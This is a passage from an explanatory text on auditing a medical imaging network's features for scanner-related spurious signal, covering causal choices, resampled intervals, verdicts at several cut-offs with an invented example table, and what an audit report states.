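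This principle excludes raw correlations from a scanner audit because they include the effect of the disease. It may also exclude the strongest-first rule if the question is whether a feature responds to the scanner, because that rule can hide a real response. In the example, all nine remaining audits with a cut-off of 0.2 would then classify the feature as spurious. For age, the auditor could run one set of audits that allows the path through heart disease and another that does not. Pooling the two sets would make a medical disagreement look like statistical uncertainty.

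### How to report a verdict

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by reporting how strongly each feature responds, with an interval, and then giving the verdict at several cut-offs. To get the interval, the auditor can resample the films many times and recalculate a and b. A feature is above a cut-off only if its whole interval is above it, and below only if its whole interval is below. Otherwise it is undecided. Here is an invented example:

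| Feature | a | b | Nuisance share (95% interval) | Cut-off 0.2 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.09) | Below | Below | Below |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 (0.34 to 0.46) | Above | Below | Below |
| C | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.45 (0.15 to 0.75) | Undecided | Undecided | Below |
| D | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.93 (0.88 to 0.97) | Above | Above | Above |

If the auditor uses 0.2 and 0.8 as the boundaries of the mixed class, A is legitimate, B is mixed and D is spurious. C is undecided because it responds weakly to both fluid and scanner, which makes its share hard to estimate. The verdicts on A and D would be the same with any of the three cut-offs, but the verdict on B depends on the auditor's standard.

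The report should also state:

- the task, the hospitals where the network will be used, and the causal paths it may use
- the number of films for each combination of diagnosis and scanner
- which variable the auditor held fixed, and how accurate its labels are
- how many features the auditor tested, and the correction for multiple tests
- the margin for calling a feature clean, and the reason for it
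- which cut-offs the auditor chose before seeing the results

An undecided verdict is more useful with an estimate of how much data would settle it. The width of an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of films. If the estimate for C stayed at 0.45, its whole interval would lie above 0.2 with about 1.4 times as many films, but it would take about 36 times as many for the interval to lie below 0.5.
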